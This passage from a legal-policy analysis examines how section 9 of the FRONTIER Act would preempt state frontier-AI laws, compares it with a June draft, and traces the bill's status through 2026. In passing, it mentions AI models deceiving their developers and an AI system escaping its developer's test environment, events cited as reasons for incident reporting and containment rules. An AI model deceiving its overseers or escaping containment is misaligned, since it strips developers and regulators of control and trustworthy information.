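The bill defines catastrophic risk almost as the state frontier laws do, and under its definition only frontier models can pose one. A state could therefore still require a small company to publish safety tests of a model specialized in biology, a requirement that section 121 would have prevented.

Section 9 expressly preserves four kinds of state law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for those who deploy or use AI systems, laws that protect minors, and rules on how a state government buys and uses AI. The exception for minors is unusually strong because it applies to developers too. A state could order companies to train their models not to encourage children to harm themselves, which Section 121 would plainly have barred.

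The state rules that the bill would bar do not exactly match the federal rules it would create. The incident-reporting subject covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the examples include the failure of a safety measure. Section 9 might therefore bar a state from requiring every chatbot developer to report cases in which a failed filter contributed to an adult's suicide, although the federal duty to report covers only frontier models. The state could cite the subject's heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", to argue for a narrower reading. States would also lose the power to require developers to obtain a safety license before release, although the bill creates no federal license.

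In another respect, section 9 covers surprisingly little. The bill's wording would apparently let a state ban the release of any model that gives useful help with biological weapons, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. Yet the ban would burden developers far more than another transparency report would.

A developer would probably answer by citing the exception for deployers and users, which protects a state law only if the law imposes no "substantive obligations" on developers regarding "model development, training, evaluation, or release". But this condition limits the exception without widening the ban, so a law outside the three subjects still doesn't need an exception.

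Implied preemption would be a better argument for the developer. Section 8 of the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A developer could argue that a state ban interferes with that federal judgment. Federal officials can restrict a model on those grounds only through Section 8, but that limit doesn't apply to states, so a court might well leave the state ban alone. The sponsors should say whether they want states to have this power.

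### What "new" means for the existing state laws

The bill never defines "new", so whether the clause preempts SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 depends on how that word is read. Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names all three. But people do not ordinarily call a duty new if it was already law.

"New" most naturally refers to time. On that reading, the three laws would survive, but no state could strengthen its law or pass a similar one after the federal act took effect. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties. A state could then keep requirements that match the federal ones but would lose any that go further, such as New York's broader ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary implies that all three laws would lose their disclosure, audit and reporting duties, in which case "new" would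 have almost no effect.

A comparison with the June draft favors the reading based on time. In that draft, Obernolte and Trahan barred states from acting to "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a development law. Section 9 omits "continue in effect", the phrase that most clearly covered existing laws, and adds a word that points to future ones. On this reading, "enforce" would still stop a state from applying a law passed in defiance of the ban. Congress also has clearer wording for barring only requirements that go beyond federal law, such as "in addition to, or different than" in the meat inspection statute.

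The sponsors, however, seem to want the bill to end the three state laws' existing duties. Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", which they would not get if those laws remained in force alongside the federal one. A judge might give that purpose some weight, but courts now rely mainly on the text, so the duties would probably survive if Congress passed the bill as written.

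Commentators differ on how to read the clause. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as stopping states from "passing new laws". Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also refers to "new state laws". Another essay, *Congress moves at tech pace*, follows the sponsors' summary and treats the three existing laws as displaced.

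Some cases would be hard even if "new" refers only to time. New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the RAISE Act, and a rule issued after the federal act would probably impose a new obligation even though the RAISE Act came first. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but companies do not have to hire an auditor until 2028. If the federal act became law in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the obligation dates from when the legislature created it or from when companies must first comply.

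Critics called the June clause a "freeze", but the word would fit this result much better. California, New York and Illinois would keep their existing frontier laws, while the other 47 states could not copy them. The sponsors could avoid the dispute by naming the laws they mean to displace, or by exempting state duties imposed before a set date.

### A ban with no end date

Neither section 9 nor the bill's federal duties have a sunset, so both would last until Congress repealed them. Congress would no longer have to renew the ban to keep the audits, as it would have under the June draft's joint expiry. That was the main danger of the joint expiry. But if a court decided that section 9 did displace SB 53, California could not expect to get its law back in 2030.

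Permanence also makes Bullock's worry about locking in the rules of 2026 more serious, though for fewer subjects. The Commerce Department would have to review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, so it could respond to some changes in the technology. But it could only raise, not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine the bill's coverage. If companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would escape the federal duties unless Congress amended the law. States could at least regulate disclosure and audits for such models, because section 9 restricts those subjects only for frontier models.

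### Four state laws under both clauses

The difference between the clauses is largest for California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. Section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risks, whereas the AB 2013 summaries cover matters such as ownership, copyright and personal information. A company would have only a weak argument that a list of datasets relates to catastrophic risks because it might help outsiders judge whether a model had learned dangerous biology. Almost any fact about a model might be useful in that way.

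Colorado's SB 189 also requires some developers to describe their training data, but that duty is unrelated to catastrophic risk, so a court would not need to ask whether a company trained its own model or bought one. That helps because the FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's definition of a model as a set of weights. It instead uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence as a machine-based *system*, which blurs the distinction that section 121 depended on.

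Idaho's chatbot law is safe because it falls outside the three subjects and because the exception for minors covers much of what it requires. Of the four laws, section 9 seriously threatens only SB 53. Even if section 9 preempted SB 53's framework and reporting duties, the law's whistleblower protections would very probably survive, since a ban on firing an employee is not a rule about developer disclosure, outside audits or incident reports.

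| State law | Section 121 of the June draft | Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 (training data) | Mostly suspended for three years | Survives |
| Colorado SB 189 (automated decisions) | Almost all survives; descriptions of training data at risk | Survives |
| Idaho Conversational AI Safety Act | Very probably survives | Survives |
| California SB 53 (frontier safety) | Suspended for three years, then very probably revives | Existing duties probably survive, but California cannot add to them; on the sponsors' reading, most fall permanently |

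### Which criticisms the redraft answers

Most of the objections about consumer protection do not apply to the narrower clause. States could still regulate how companies train hiring models, which voices they copy and what data they use to train children's chatbots. Child safety groups would still gain nothing from the bill, but it would not threaten the state laws they support.

The sponsors also fixed weaknesses in several of the federal duties. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents now include a model deceiving its developer in a dangerous way. Large developers would have to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use, hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, and publish a redacted report. A federally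 licensed organization would judge whether the safeguards of "very large" developers were adequate. These developers are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

Nat Purser, policy director of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, had been concerned about the June draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Purser praised the redraft's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" but still wanted changes.

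The objection that Congress is turning a minimum standard into a maximum still applies to frontier safety. A state that found the federal reports too vague or the audits too lenient could not require better ones. The enforcement problem Bullock identified also remains. A very large developer would have to explain within 14 days how it planned to respond to an auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would then judge the plan. But the bill sets no fine for failing to correct a fault, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent danger.

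The redraft is worse for whistleblowers than the June text. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped whistleblower protections entirely, even though the bill lets any member of the public report an incident to the government. An engineer could file a report, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

The bill also depends on an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write the rules, receive the reports and license the auditors. Most of the rules would be due within 180 days. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no appropriations for the office, whereas the June draft authorized money for CAISI. If section 9 displaced existing state laws, the bill would also bring back the June draft's first-year enforcement gap.

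ARI opposed the June draft but accepts narrow preemption, under certain conditions, in its principles for a federal frontier law. It argues that the government must do the checking itself at first, because an independent market in AI auditing does not yet exist. The FRONTIER Act relies on that market from the start, although it delays the adequacy assessments until a year after Commerce has licensed an organization able to do them. Companies would therefore not have to hire auditors before any were available, but a state could not require audits under a new law in the meantime.

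A court could create a longer gap. If judges struck down the federal audits but left section 9 in force, states could not pass audit laws to replace them. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal version might not survive a legal challenge. Adding a sentence to the bill that suspends the ban for any subject whose federal rules are not in effect would solve both problems and bring the preemption closer to one-to-one.

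The FRONTIER Act doesn't address the objection that the June clause was too narrow. It still leaves the regulation of deployment and use to the states, and it returns most regulation of model development to them as well. In exchange, supporters of preemption get a ban with no expiry date on the state laws it still covers.

### Where the legislation stood in December 2026

The June text remained a discussion draft, and its sponsors presented the FRONTIER Act as part of the same broader framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce and the Science, Space, and Technology committees on 23 July. Neither committee had voted on it by 9 September.

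Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, had wanted a markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, that month. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). When the sponsors introduced the bill, Houchin had cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment as a reason for it.

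The House was slow to act on AI bills in general. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. That week Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

Other Democrats have since offered plans. On one day in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks. The draft bill would help injured people seek compensation, which the FRONTIER Act's audits do not provide.

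The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Democratic committee leaders will probably be more receptive to groups that want a federal floor. They will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably President Trump's signature, so the negotiation will probably still include some form of preemption.

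H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect two days earlier. If the bill were reintroduced and a later Congress passed section 9 with its wording unchanged, New York and Illinois could argue that most of the duties in their laws were already in force and therefore not "new". Any other state that passed a frontier law in the meantime could make much the same argument.
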